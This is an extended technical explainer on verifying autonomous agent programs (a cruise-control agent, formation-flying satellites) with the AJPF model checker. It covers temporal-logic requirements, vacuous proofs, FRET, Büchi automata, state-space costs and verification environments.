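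This formula is false if the agent can keep believing "safe" forever after the percept disappears. The stricter `[](B(car, safe) -> P(safe))` would fail even for a good program, because a Gwendolen agent's beliefs lag behind its percepts by a cycle or more.

### Three requirements for the cruise-control agent

The first requirement is that whenever the car accelerates, it believes the gap is safe:

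```
[] (D(car, accelerate) -> B(car, safe))
```

When Dennis and colleagues checked this on their EASS program in 2013, they covered every combination of the four percepts, including the odd case where the driver brakes and accelerates at the same time.

The formula is a little stricter than the English. Suppose the driver presses the accelerator, the agent commands `accelerate`, and the gap then closes. In the plain Gwendolen version, the agent drops "safe" a moment before it brakes. During that moment its last action is still `accelerate`, so the formula is false by the published definition of `D`, even though accelerating was the right choice when the agent made it. The proof succeeded for the EASS program, so either the tool treats past actions differently from the definition or this state never arose at a point where AJPF checked the formula.

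A second requirement might be that the car brakes when the gap is not safe, unless the driver does so or the gap opens again. A first attempt is:

```
[] (~B(car, safe) -> <> (D(car, brake) || B(car, driver_brakes) || B(car, safe)))
```

The cruise-control program does not satisfy this. Its braking plan responds to the loss of the belief "safe", and an agent that starts up too close to the car in front has never had that belief to lose. If nothing changes, it waits without ever commanding the brakes. The engineer then has to decide whether the program is wrong or the requirement is. If only a gap that *stops* being safe matters, the formula needs to begin later:

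```
[] (B(car, safe) ->
    [] (~B(car, safe) -> <> (D(car, brake) || B(car, driver_brakes) || B(car, safe))))
```

The third requirement concerns goals: if the car is not at the speed limit, it should be trying to get there. The direct translation, `[](B(car, at_speed_limit) || G(car, at_speed_limit))`, is again too strict. When the car drops below the limit, the agent removes the belief in one cycle and takes on the goal in a later one, so for a short time it has neither. Allowing for the delay gives:

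```
[] <> (B(car, at_speed_limit) || G(car, at_speed_limit))
```

This tolerates gaps of any length, provided that each one ends.

### Proofs that establish too little

A formula of the form "always, if p then q" is *vacuously* true when p never happens. It is easy to write one by accident. An engineer might think that the first cruise-control requirement should be about intended actions, and write:

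```
[] (ItD(car, accelerate) -> B(car, safe))
```

In the cruise-control program, `accelerate` is always the first step of its plan. The agent selects the plan and carries out this step in the same cycle. AJPF checks the formula at the end of the cycle, when the step is no longer in the intention. The condition is therefore never true at a checked state, so the formula would hold even if the agent accelerated without believing "safe".

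Missing inputs have the same effect. Dennis and colleagues note that their search robot learns of a human only through perception. Unless the checker supplies that percept, it examines only runs in which the robot never sees anyone, so it passes any requirement about what the robot does after finding someone. A simple safeguard is to use AJPF to try to prove that the requirement's condition never occurs, for example `[] ~D(car, accelerate)`. This check should fail and give a counterexample run in which the condition occurs.

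Other formulas can fail, but not in all the cases that matter. One of the 2013 requirements for a group of satellites was that the leader never believes it has assigned a satellite to two positions at once. In print, the formula is:

□B position(ag1, left) ⇒ ¬(B position(ag1, middle) ∧ B position(ag1, right))

The "and" should be an "or". As it stands, the formula forbids the leader to believe in all three positions together, but permits left and middle. The "always" also covers only the first belief. If the leader starts without having assigned anyone, it does not *always* believe that the satellite is on the left, so the whole formula is true whatever happens later. The check covered 1,563 states and took almost 11 minutes on a dual-core 2.8 GHz MacBook with 8 GB of memory. The mistake may be only in the printed version. A correct requirement needs one formula for each pair of positions,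 such as:

```
[] (~B(lead, position(ag1, left)) || ~B(lead, position(ag1, middle)))
```

A third kind of weak requirement covers only what the agent believes it has done. When the search robot finds a human, its plan is to send a message to the lifting robot and then add the belief that it has sent the message. Dennis and colleagues verified that if the search robot believes it has found someone, it eventually believes it has sent the message. This shows that the plan runs to its end, which is useful to know because another intention could have blocked it. But the robot would record the message as sent even if the message got lost on the way. A requirement about the action itself, using `D`, would be somewhat stronger, and a requirement about the lifting robot's beliefs would be stronger still.

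### Structured English and FRET

Few engineers write requirements in temporal logic. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) lets them use a restricted form of English, called FRETish, and generates the formula. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, describe its current form. A requirement has up to seven fields:

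| Field | What it gives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| scope | the mode in which the requirement applies | in cruise mode |
| condition | what calls for the response | whenever gap_unsafe |
| component (compulsory) | the part of the system responsible | the Car |
| "shall" (compulsory) | marks the sentence as a requirement | shall |
| probability | how likely the response must be | with probability > 0.99 |
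| timing | when the response must hold | immediately |
| response (compulsory) | what must be true | satisfy braking |

FRET selects a formula template from a requirement's scope, condition type and timing, then inserts the user's terms. Eight scopes, two condition options and ten timings gave 160 combinations, and the 2025 extension raised the total to 560. Mavridou and colleagues tested the new formulas by generating random models and comparing each formula's result with what the English should mean.

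In FRETish, "upon gap_unsafe" requires a response at the moment when the gap becomes unsafe, while "whenever gap_unsafe" requires one at every moment when it is unsafe. The position of the probability also affects a requirement's meaning. Mavridou and colleagues put it after the condition to avoid a problem related to vacuity. If the probability came at the front and covered the whole sentence, a system could satisfy "if A, then B" with high probability simply because A was rare, even if B never followed.

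If the user leaves out the timing, FRET assumes "eventually", the weakest reasonable choice. In the case studies reviewed in *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), "eventually", whether written or assumed, was among the three most common timings. By contrast, in *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) turned 146 requirements from a hazard analysis of a robot that helps people get dressed into 117 distinct FRETish ones, and 70.1% of these used "immediately" or "before". For example, the robot must immediately stop moving if it loses track of the user. FRET did not settle what vague words meant, so an expert on the robot had to decide, over about ten hours of discussion, that "high accuracy" meant a probability of at least 0.9 and that "timely" meant within 5 ticks in one place and within 30 seconds in another.

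AJPF can handle "before", since until and release can put events in order. "Immediately" is harder, as Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, found with a robot that must stop immediately when an obstacle is within 5 cm. They replaced "immediately" with "eventually", explaining that AJPF has no operator for "in the next state" and no explicit time. For the car, the options compare as follows:

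| Timing | Formula | Can AJPF's language express it? | What violates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| immediately | always (unsafe → braking) | yes | any state in which the gap is unsafe and the car is not braking |
| at the next timepoint | always (unsafe → next braking) | no | an unsafe gap with no braking one state later |
| eventually | always (unsafe → eventually braking) | yes | only a run in which the gap is unsafe and the car never brakes from then on |

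In FRET, "immediately" means at the same timepoint, so AJPF could check the strict formula even though its property language has no "next" operator. But a Gwendolen agent would fail the check, because it needs at least one more cycle to act on a new belief. Engineers usually use "immediately" to mean "within a fraction of a second", and checking that requires a model with clocks, such as the one used for vehicle platoons.

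Because "eventually" sets no deadline, the changed requirement loses most of its usefulness. No test or accident log could show a violation, because every log ends and the robot might have stopped later. The new wording rules out only an agent that ignores the obstacle for ever. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave real-time checking to future work.

FRET's formula also describes the robot's actual state, and FRETish has no word for belief. Benjumea and colleagues added the belief operators by hand, so "whenever too close, eventually stopped" became "whenever the agent believes it is too close, it eventually believes it has stopped". An engineer who approved the English sentence might not notice the difference. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* suggests translating verified formulas back into ordinary language so people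 without a background in logic can compare them with the requirements they intended.

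## How the AJPF model checker explores an agent program

AJPF proves a requirement by exploring every possible execution of the agent program. An ordinary Java virtual machine follows only one execution, so AJPF runs the agent program inside two additional layers of software.

### From agent program to virtual machine

The agent program, such as the cruise-control code, is the top layer. A parser turns it into Java objects that represent its beliefs, plans and intentions.

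The layer below it is the Gwendolen interpreter, a Java program built from AIL classes that carries out the reasoning cycle on those objects. Each formal rule is a Java class with two main methods. For the rule that removes a belief, one method tests whether the next step of the current intention is a removal, and the other deletes the belief and creates the event.

AJPF's lowest layer is Java PathFinder's virtual machine, which executes the agent program's interpreter and goes back to try the alternatives whenever more than one thing could happen next. This virtual machine is itself a Java program, so it needs an ordinary Java virtual machine to run on.

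The only choices AJPF explores are which agent acts next and which percepts and messages arrive. During checking, a stand-in for the real world picks the percepts and messages at random.

On its own, Java PathFinder checks for deadlocks, failed assertions and unhandled exceptions, and its open-source version did not support temporal logic. *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs* (Bordini, Dennis and colleagues, 2008) describes how AJPF adds this support. A controller runs one reasoning cycle of an agent, checks the requirement being verified, and repeats.

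Some of the same researchers had earlier translated programs in another agent language, AgentSpeak, into the input languages of existing model checkers. With the AIL, a new language needs only an interpreter. Dennis and colleagues wrote one for SAAPL, a small language, in about a week and one for GOAL in about two. They then checked a system in which agents written in these two languages worked with a Gwendolen agent.

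### Büchi automata

AJPF negates the requirement and turns the negation into a *Büchi automaton*, a finite set of states joined by arrows that each carry a condition. One or more of the states are starting states, and some are accepting states. The automaton reads a run of the program one moment at a time and can follow any arrow whose condition holds at that moment. It accepts the run if at least one path it can follow from a starting state visits accepting states infinitely often.

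The negation of "the car accelerates only if it believes the gap is safe" is "at some point, the car's last action is `accelerate` and it does not believe the gap is safe". Two states are enough for this:

| From | Condition | To |
|---|---|---|
| watching (start) | none | watching |
| watching | last action is `accelerate`, and no belief "safe" | violated (accepting) |
| violated | none | violated |

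On a run that meets the requirement, the automaton can only stay in "watching", so it does not accept the run. If the car accelerates without believing "safe", the automaton can move to "violated" and stay there forever.

The words "infinitely often" matter more for a requirement such as "the car eventually brakes", which no single moment can violate. The automaton for its negation, "the car never brakes", needs only one state. That state is accepting and has an arrow back to itself that can be followed only while the car is not braking. As soon as the car brakes, the automaton has no arrow to follow and cannot accept the run.

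### The search, step by step

1. AJPF negates the requirement and builds the automaton.
2. It runs one reasoning cycle of one agent. If a choice arises, Java PathFinder saves the state and takes the first option.
3. At the end of the cycle, AJPF tests the automaton's conditions against the agent's current beliefs, goals and actions, and advances the automaton. Several arrows may apply, so it keeps track of every state that the automaton could be in.
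4. If the automaton has no state left to be in, nothing that happens later on this branch can violate the requirement. AJPF abandons the branch and logs "Always True from Now On".
5. Otherwise, it compares the combined state of the program and the automaton with those it has already seen. If the state is new, it returns to step 2.
6. If the new state closes a loop that passes through an accepting state, the program could repeat that loop for ever and violate the requirement. AJPF stops and reports the path as a counterexample. It does the same if the program ends while the automaton is in an accepting state.
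7. If there is no such loop, AJPF backtracks to the most recent choice with an untried option. When no options remain anywhere, it has proved the requirement.

The automaton runs alongside the agent program inside Java PathFinder's virtual machine, which saves and restores the state of both together. AJPF can therefore find a violation before it has built the whole graph of program states.

For step 6, Bordini and colleagues described a loop "consisting only of accepting states". The definition requires only one accepting state on the loop, so a tool that followed their wording literally would miss some violations. Dennis's 2024 manual refers to the standard method instead.

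Java PathFinder doesn't require fair scheduling among agents, so in a system with several agents it also explores runs in which one acts forever and the others never act. Such a run could violate almost any requirement that something eventually happens. The interpreter avoids this by putting an agent to sleep when it has nothing to do, which forces the others to act.

### Finding a missing "safe"

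Suppose a programmer deletes "safe" from the cruise-control agent's acceleration rule:

```
can_accelerate :- ~driver_accelerates, ~driver_brakes;
```

The search below applies Gwendolen's rules by hand to the plain version of the program. It assumes that percepts can change at the start and after each action. Four yes-or-no percepts give 16 possible combinations each time. The search first tries the combination in which the driver is braking, the gap is unsafe and the car is below the speed limit.

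| Cycle | Percepts at the end | What the agent does | Automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `driver_brakes` | Takes on the goal of reaching the speed limit | watching |
| 2 | `driver_brakes` | Adds the belief that the driver is braking | watching |
| 3 | `driver_brakes` | Finds that `can_accelerate` fails and suspends the goal's intention | watching |
| 4 | `driver_brakes` | Responds to the driver's braking by commanding `brake` | watching |
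| 5 | `driver_brakes` | Has nothing to do and sleeps | watching |

No further action will follow, so the percepts will not change. The automaton is not in an accepting state, and this branch contains no violation. AJPF backtracks to the choice after the `brake` command in cycle 4. Suppose the next option is no percepts, because the driver has released the brake while the gap is still unsafe.

| Cycle | Percepts at the end | What the agent does | Automaton |
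|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | none | Commands `brake`, then perceives that the driver has stopped braking | watching |
| 5 | none | Removes the belief that the driver is braking | watching |
| 6 | none | Finds that `can_accelerate` holds, so the wait is over | watching |
| 7 | none | Finds no plan for the released brake and discards the event | watching |
| 8 | none | Takes on its goal again | watching |
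| 9 | none | Commands `accelerate` | can move to violated |
| 10 | none | Executes `wait` | violated |
| 11 | none | Takes on its goal again | violated |
| 12 | none | Commands `accelerate`, which leads to the same state as after cycle 9 | violated |

Cycles 10 to 12 form a loop through an accepting state, so AJPF reports the path. On this path, a driver who is too close to the car in front takes a foot off the brake, and the agent accelerates. With the original rule, `can_accelerate` would still have failed in cycle 6, and the agent would have kept waiting.

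A shorter counterexample exists, because the agent would have accelerated in cycle 2 if the first option had been no percepts. AJPF found this longer one first because it follows each branch to its end before trying the next, and it stops at the first violation it finds.

The first violation may also be less interesting, as in the case from the previous section where the gap closes just after the car has rightly accelerated. An engineer therefore has to read the counterexample before deciding whether to repair the program or the formula.

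AJPF's own report is harder to read than these tables. In one example, Dennis checks the false claim that an agent carrying a flag will eventually believe it is holding a block. AJPF prints seven numbered program states, each paired with the number of an automaton state. To see what happened in those states, the user has to log the agents' actions, which slows the search. AJPF can also record the choices along a branch so that the user can replay them in the ordinary interpreter.

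### Keeping the number of states down

Java PathFinder was designed for Java programs in general, and on its own it would save many states that make no difference to an agent. For example, it would try every order in which the interpreter could set up several agents, although the order does not affect what they do later. Bordini and colleagues prevented this by making the set-up an *atomic section*, a stretch of code within which Java PathFinder does not backtrack. They report that this cut typical checking times by 30–40%. They also used atomic sections within the reasoning cycle.

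*State matching* is the comparison in step 5. If the interpreter counted its cycles, for instance, the states after cycles 9 and 12 would differ in the counter even if they were otherwise identical. AJPF would not detect the loop, and the search might never end. An interpreter's developers can exclude such a field from the comparison with the annotation `@FilterField`, but they must judge that the field cannot affect the agent's behaviour.

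Bordini and colleagues compared AJPF with unmodified Java PathFinder in 2008, on one machine that they did not describe. Their single agent had to pick up an object:

| | Java PathFinder | AJPF |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 7 min 3 s | 4 s |
| States visited | 11,080 | 11 |
| Bytecode instructions | 235,599,025 | 1,051,314 |
| Peak memory | 59 MB | 26 MB |

They reported a speed-up of more than 150 times, although the times in their table give about 106.

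### What checking once per cycle could miss

AJPF checks the requirement only at the end of each reasoning cycle, because checking after every formal rule would add states and the search could branch each time the automaton advanced. Bordini and colleagues warn users not to write requirements that depend on what happens between checks.

In plain Gwendolen, relatively little can happen between checks, because the agent executes only one step per cycle and perception does not change its beliefs directly. In EASS, the variant for physical systems, perception does change beliefs directly, which could hide a violation. Suppose a faulty agent commands `accelerate` without believing "safe", and later in the same cycle its sensors report a safe gap. By the end of the cycle, the agent believes "safe" and the formula is true. If the checker tries every combination of percepts, it will find the fault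 on another branch, where the gap stays unsafe. But that branch may be missing if an engineer has restricted the percepts to save time.

An AJPF setting can make the checks even less frequent. By default, AJPF creates a state at the end of every cycle. If the user turns this off, AJPF creates states only where Java PathFinder would, for instance when it has to choose between two agents. Dennis cautions that the search can then skip states that matter, especially for requirements about intended actions.

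### The 2012 benchmarks

Dennis and colleagues evaluated AJPF in their paper on model checking agent languages, published online in 2011 and in print in 2012. They did not say what hardware they used.

In the first scenario, a manager agent needed help with one or two goals. It asked the other agents in turn and accepted the first that could do the job. The researchers proved, for systems of up to six agents, that the manager would eventually believe all its goals had been achieved.

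The second scenario was an auction, where they proved that the highest bidder would eventually believe it had won. In more complicated versions, agents could pool their bids, so two agents with 100 and 150, for example, could beat a rival's 200. In the most elaborate version, an agent that lost despite pooling its bid stopped trusting its partner and looked for another.

In both scenarios, the number of states grew exponentially with the number of agents. Even the examples that took a considerable time to check had fewer than 500,000 states, which is small for model checking.

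The number of states also depended on the requirement being checked. For three agents bidding for one goal, it ranged from 79 for "eventually one of two agents has the goal" to 294 for a requirement that one agent always responds to a request. Replacing "has the goal" with "intends the goal" left the count at 79. This fits the researchers' expectation that the operators for beliefs, goals and intentions would add no more states than ordinary yes-or-no facts.

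The third test was a comparison with the earlier AgentSpeak work. Two robots, notionally on Mars, clear two pieces of garbage from a five-by-five grid. One finds the garbage and carries it to the other, which burns it. The researchers translated the AgentSpeak program into Gwendolen and checked the same requirement about the first robot's intention to continue its search.

| Method | States | Time | States per second |
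|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpeak translated for Spin | 333,413 | 65 seconds | about 5,100 |
| AgentSpeak in Java PathFinder | 236,946 | 18 hours | 3.7 |
| Gwendolen in AJPF | 23,655 | 9 hours | 0.7 |

AJPF explored a tenth as many states as the older Java PathFinder method and took half the time. The comparison is rough because the older method's figures came from earlier papers, and Java PathFinder had changed since then. Dennis and colleagues concluded only that supporting many languages was unlikely to have made checking slower. Spin was still about 500 times as fast as AJPF.

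### Why a few thousand states can take hours

AJPF does much more work per state than Spin because it usually has to run a whole reasoning cycle to get from one state to the next. The interpreter runs this cycle in ordinary Java code, which Java PathFinder executes slowly because its virtual machine is itself a program running on another Java virtual machine.

Dennis's manual includes the output from a check of two rescue agents, run in March 2023 on unstated hardware. The check took 14 seconds and found 2,055 new states. Java PathFinder executed 116,768,553 bytecode instructions, or about 57,000 for each new state, and used up to 2.4 GB of memory. This was a small tutorial program with a simple requirement. One check in a later study of vehicle platoons took 12 hours.

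Most of the time goes into generating the program's states, so a faster checking algorithm would not help much. *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, by Dennis, Fisher and Webster, describes how AJPF can export these states to the model checkers Spin and Prism, but AJPF still has to generate them first. In 2011, Dennis and colleagues hoped for a larger speedup from running parts of the interpreter directly on the host computer's Java virtual machine. The current code does this for some methods.

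### What has to be trusted

A successful check is only as reliable as the software that produced it. Dennis and colleagues did not prove that the AIL's Java classes follow the formal rules of the languages they implement, which they considered a significant task in its own right. Because AJPF runs the actual interpreter, the check covers what the interpreter does even if it departs from Gwendolen's rules, and the result still applies to a car that uses the same interpreter. If the interpreter does depart from the rules, the result might not apply to a different implementation of Gwendolen, and someone who reasons from the rules by hand, as in the search above, could reach a wrong conclusion.

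AJPF could miss a bug in the interpreter's belief test, because it uses the same test as the agent's guards to decide whether the agent believes "safe". If the test succeeded when it should fail, the agent would accelerate into an unsafe gap and the requirement would still pass.

The checker itself could also be wrong. If the developers exclude a field that affects the agent, AJPF may treat two different states as the same and never explore what follows from the second. Java PathFinder also matches states using hashes, which are short codes calculated from each state. If it compares only the hashes, it could confuse two different states that happen to share one, although this should be very rare. Faults in the code that builds or advances the automaton could also hide violations. An engineer can confirm a counterexample by replaying it in the ordinary interpreter, but a successful check is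 harder to confirm because it leaves no single run to replay.

Finally, the software that AJPF checks differs slightly from the software that controls the machine. In use, the agent runs on an ordinary Java virtual machine. According to the MCAPL Project's repository, the framework also contains alternative versions of some methods and classes, which run only during model checking to save time. AJPF checks the agent program exactly as written, but it could miss an error in the normal versions of this underlying Java code. It can also check only a single program on a single computer, so engineers have to model a system spread over several computers as one program.

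### The tool today

As of October 2025, the latest version of *The MCAPL Framework* (2024) in the Zenodo software archive was version 7, from July 2024. The developers also keep a development branch on GitHub. The 2024 release includes its own copy of Java PathFinder, which prints build information dated January 2012 in Dennis's examples.

That copy makes the release depend on Java 8, which can make the framework awkward to install. Dennis warns that recent versions of the Eclipse programming environment force the build to use Java 11 without giving a clear error message. The standard build includes regression tests that take just under 15 minutes on a 3 GHz MacBook with 16 GB of memory.

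The dependence on Java 8 also affects what a proof covers. A team whose robot uses a newer version of Java has to either keep Java 8 for the agent or run the agent on a version that this copy of Java PathFinder does not support. In the second case, the deployed system differs from the checked one in one more way, and the team would need separate evidence, such as tests, that the agent behaves the same on both versions.

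## Replacing sensors and the physical world during checking

AJPF runs the agent program during a check, but it cannot run the physical system the program controls, such as a satellite. A Java program called the *verification environment* therefore replaces the sensors, the controller and the world around them. What the check proves depends on which percepts this environment can supply, and when. Dennis and colleagues kept the environment simple by using an architecture in which all percepts reach the agent through a single channel.

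### Four engines

The architecture comes from their work on satellites that fly in formation.

| Engine | What it does on a satellite | Language |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Reads the sensors, runs the feedback controller and sets the valves | MATLAB |
| Continuous | Carries out numerical calculations, such as a path to a new position | MATLAB |
| Abstraction | Turns readings into beliefs, and decisions into commands | EASS |
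| Reasoning | Decides what to do | EASS |

The reasoning engine, which is the agent program, has no direct contact with the physical and continuous engines. It gets information about the world from *shared beliefs*, a set of facts that it and the abstraction engine can both read and change. To act, it sends a request to the abstraction engine, which works out the details and passes the request on.

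EASS (Engineering Autonomous Space Software) is the variant of Gwendolen that supports this arrangement. An EASS agent is a pair of programs with the same name, one for the abstraction engine and one for the reasoning engine. The commands `assert_shared` and `remove_shared` change the shared beliefs. The reasoning engine uses `perf(brake)` to send the abstraction engine a request to take on a perform goal called `brake`.

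According to Dennis, the system uses two programs mainly because BDI programs cannot process raw sensor data fast enough and fill up with intentions for handling percepts. The abstraction engine passes on only what the reasoning engine needs. As a rule of thumb, it should turn "distance = 5.4 m" into "too close", and the command "slow down" into "apply a deceleration of 1 m/s²". Dennis adds that finding a good balance between the two programs often takes experimenting.

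### From a pressure reading to a valve

Each satellite had thrusters along three axes, x, y and z. Each thruster had two fuel lines, so that the satellite could switch to the second if the first ruptured. The abstraction engine receives regular readings for each thruster, including the fuel pressure at its outlet. Suppose this pressure drops from 65.3 to 0.4 in the x thruster (the paper gives no units). These are the rules that respond, in simplified form:

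```
/* abstraction engine: reading to belief */
+thruster(X, ..., P, ...) : {~B broken(X), P < 1} <- assert_shared(broken(X));

/* reasoning engine: belief to decision */
repairable(X, with(change_line(X))) :- thruster_line(X, 1);
+broken(X) : {B repairable(X, with(Y)), ~B fixed(X), ~B aborted} <- perf(Y);

/* abstraction engine: decision to valve command */
+!change_line(X) [perform] : {B thruster_line(X, 1)} <-
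      set_valves(X, off, on, on),
      remove_shared(thruster_line(X, 1)), assert_shared(thruster_line(X, 2)),
      wait, remove_shared(broken(X));
```

The pressure is below the threshold of 1, so the abstraction engine adds `broken(x)` to the shared beliefs, but not the pressure value itself. The reasoning engine infers that it can repair the thruster, because the thruster is still on its first fuel line, and requests `change_line(x)`. The abstraction engine then calls a MATLAB function that sets the x thruster's valves to off, on, and on.

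Finally, the abstraction engine waits for the change to take effect and removes `broken(x)` without confirming that the repair worked. If the pressure is still low, the next reading restores the belief. The thruster is now on its second line, so the reasoning engine has no repair left to try. It then abandons the satellite's position, informs the separate agent that coordinates the formation and switches off the satellite's thrusters.

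### Listing the possible percepts

To check the reasoning engine, Dennis and colleagues removed the other three engines. They used the abstraction engine's code only as a source of information. Every percept that can reach the reasoning engine appears there in a command that changes the shared beliefs, so they could read off the whole list. For the satellite, it was:

- `close_to(Pos)`: the satellite is near a position in the formation;
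- `get_close_to(Pos, P)`: P is a path to that position;
- `broken(X)`: a thruster is broken;
- `thruster_bank_line(X, B, L)`: a thruster is using a certain fuel line (`thruster_line` in the simplified code).

The continuous engine generates a name for each path it calculates, so the list of possible percepts could have been endless. One placeholder name could stand for all of them because the reasoning engine passes the names on without examining them.

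Agents also receive messages, which the researchers listed by reading the programs of the agents that send them. This method leaves out corrupted messages and messages from unknown agents. The researchers made all these lists by hand and hoped to automate the work so that nobody could overlook an input.

Checking the reasoning engine cannot reveal mistakes in the abstraction engine. The cruise-control agent's abstraction engine adds `at_speed_limit` only when the car's speed is *above* the limit, and a similar example in Dennis's 2024 manual does the same. The car therefore always goes slightly too fast before the agent believes it has reached its goal.

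### Sixteen cases at a time

A verification environment for the cruise-control agent needs little more than this:

```
percepts = empty set
if (random.nextBoolean()) add safe
if (random.nextBoolean()) add at_speed_limit
if (random.nextBoolean()) add driver_accelerates
if (random.nextBoolean()) add driver_brakes
```

In an ordinary run, each of the last four lines makes a random yes-or-no choice, whereas AJPF tries both outcomes. With n independent yes-or-no percepts, there are 2ⁿ combinations, so the car's four percepts give 2⁴ = 16. These range from no percepts to all four, where the driver is pressing both pedals and the car is at the speed limit with a safe gap.

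The environment makes a new draw each time the agent acts. One draw at the start and one after each of three actions allow 16⁴ = 65,536 different sequences. AJPF does not have to follow each of them to the end, because many lead to states it has already explored, but every extra percept doubles the number of cases at every draw. The satellite's list of percepts is much longer than the car's. A position has eight possible values and there are three thrusters, so the first three kinds of percept alone amount to 19 yes-or-no facts, or 524,288 combinations.

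These percepts don't depend on what the agent does. After the agent commands `accelerate`, the car may or may not ever reach the speed limit. So the requirement "if the car accelerates, it eventually reaches the speed limit" fails, as it should, because the agent program doesn't guarantee a working engine. To prove that something good eventually happens, an engineer usually has to add an assumption to the formula, such as "provided that accelerating eventually brings the car to the speed limit".

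### When a proof carries over to the real system

The random environment is meant to be an *over-approximation*, a model that allows every behaviour of the real system and possibly more. A proof holds for all of the model's runs, so if these include every possible run of the real system, the proof holds for that system too.

Any extra runs can only cause false alarms, where AJPF reports a violation that could never happen. But it is not always clear which runs are extra. Dennis and colleagues pointed out that a faulty sensor could report a driver braking and accelerating at once, even though this may seem impossible.

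The argument fails if something can happen in reality that the environment never supplies. For example, if the environment never supplies the percept `broken(y)`, the proof does not cover a satellite whose y thruster fails.

Timing can cause the same problem. Real sensor readings can change at any moment, but the standard EASS environment changes its percepts only when the agent acts, and changes to the shared beliefs don't count as actions. Dennis considers this simplification comparatively safe if the agent reasons much faster than actions take effect and the world changes.

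A program can nevertheless depend on it by accident. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, used a version of the cruise-control agent with this plan (again simplified):

```
+!at_speed_limit : {B can_accelerate, ~B accelerating} <-
      -braking, +accelerating, perf(accelerate), *~accelerating;
```

The agent tests the guard, updates two beliefs about what it is doing, and then accelerates. On a road, the gap could close during those updates, and the agent would accelerate without believing "safe". This cannot happen in the verification environment, because updating a belief is not an action. A check could therefore pass the requirement that the car accelerates only when it believes the gap is safe, although the real car could violate it. The problem can arise only within a couple of reasoning cycles, and the programmer could remove it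 by putting the acceleration first.

A waiting agent takes no actions, so it would never receive new percepts from an environment that changes only after actions. The environment that Ferrando and colleagues describe also draws new percepts when the agent goes to sleep, so the search can cover cases where a gap opens while the car waits.

### The satellite study

A satellite in low Earth orbit circles the Earth in roughly 90 minutes, but a ground station can communicate with it for only 5 to 15 minutes on each pass, which is a good reason to let it make some decisions alone. In a 2013 study by Dennis and colleagues, a leader agent assigned positions in a formation, and each satellite had to move to its position and cope with one broken fuel line.

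The programs were written and tested before they were checked. In simulation, a "gremlin" agent caused hardware faults at chosen moments. In a test facility, first at Southampton and later at Sheffield, people pushed the physical satellites off course. The checks ran on a dual-core 2.8 GHz MacBook with 8 GB of memory. In these checks, "planning succeeds" means that a satellite that asks for a path eventually believes it has one, and "movement succeeds" means that a satellite that follows a path eventually believes it has arrived.

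| What they checked | Inputs supplied | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If planning and movement succeed, the satellite eventually believes it is holding the middle position | near the middle; path to the middle | 33 | 10 s |
| If movement succeeds, the satellite eventually believes it is in position, or never believes it has a path | as above | 33 | 10 s |
| If planning succeeds, the satellite eventually believes it is holding its position or has a broken thruster | as above, plus "broken" and "on line 1" for x, y and z | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
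| If planning, movement and line changes succeed, and no fault in x leads to an abort, the satellite eventually believes it is holding its position | as above, but for x only | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| If all satellites respond, the leader eventually believes they have formed a line | "holding position" messages from four satellites | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| The leader never believes it has given one satellite two positions | as above | 1,563 | 10 min 53 s |
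| The leader never believes it has given two satellites the same position | as above | 1,563 | 10 min 53 s |
| If planning and movement succeed, a follower eventually believes it has told the leader that it is holding its position | near the middle; path to the middle; orders to form and to drop a line | 472 | 3 min 34 s |
| A follower sends that message only if it believes it is holding its position | as above | 472 | 3 min 15 s |
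| If all satellites respond, the leader eventually believes they have formed a square | "holding position" messages from four satellites | 1,892 | 29 min 58 s |
| If all satellites respond, the leader eventually believes in a line after each time it believes in a square | as above | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

The restricted inputs explain much of the difference between the single-satellite checks. The first two had two percepts and so four combinations. Adding faults in all three thrusters gave eight percepts and 256 combinations, and keeping only the x thruster reduced the combinations to 16. The researchers wanted to include the other thrusters in the fourth check, but the extra assumptions made the automaton for the formula too large to build in a reasonable time.

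The leader's checks were slow for the number of states they generated. The last one took almost as long as the check with 16,609 states, probably because the leader relies heavily on reasoning rules, which make each new state slower to generate.

None of the checks supplied the percept that a thruster is on its second fuel line. This omission matters little, because the repair rule only tests whether the thruster is on its first line. When the environment does not supply the first-line percept, the agent treats the fault as one it cannot repair.

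The fourth check has a more serious weakness. It assumes that no fault in x leads to an abort, but aborting is the agent's own decision. A faulty program might abort whenever the x thruster breaks, even if it could switch fuel lines. Every run with a fault would then violate the assumption, so the formula would count as true for all of those runs. The check therefore cannot distinguish a satellite that repairs its thruster from one that always aborts. An assumption about the percepts would avoid this, for example that the thruster breaks only once and while it is on its first line.

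The printed formula about two satellites in the same position has the same misplaced "always" as the formula about two positions, so it is also weaker than its English version.

Checking exposed cases in which reports arrived in quick succession and the agent had no suitable plan. In one, the satellite had already aborted when a report arrived that another thruster had broken. In another, the satellite had repaired a thruster and then received a report that the same thruster was broken again. Neither simulation nor physical testing had revealed these cases, and Dennis and colleagues added plans to the program to handle them.

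Random percepts are good at finding this kind of error. The gremlin could cause faults only when someone had told it to, whereas AJPF tries every combination after every action. The cases are also plausible. The abstraction engine reports a thruster as broken when the pressure falls below 1 and as working when it rises above 1, so a pressure hovering around 1 could produce such reports repeatedly.

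### Leaving out what cannot happen

An engineer can shrink the search by excluding combinations that should never occur. Ferrando and colleagues call the result a *structured* environment. For the cruise-control agent, they assumed that the driver never presses both pedals at once, which leaves 12 of the 16 combinations. They also assumed that the driver accelerates only when the gap is safe, which leaves 10.

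They then checked that if a car believes the gap is safe, at every later point it will eventually believe either that the gap is safe or that the car is braking. The paper does not specify the hardware.

| Environment | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Unstructured, written by hand | 4,906 | 32 min 17 s |
| Unstructured, generated automatically | 4,906 | 30 min 37 s |
| Structured, generated automatically | 1,677 | 8 min 22 s |

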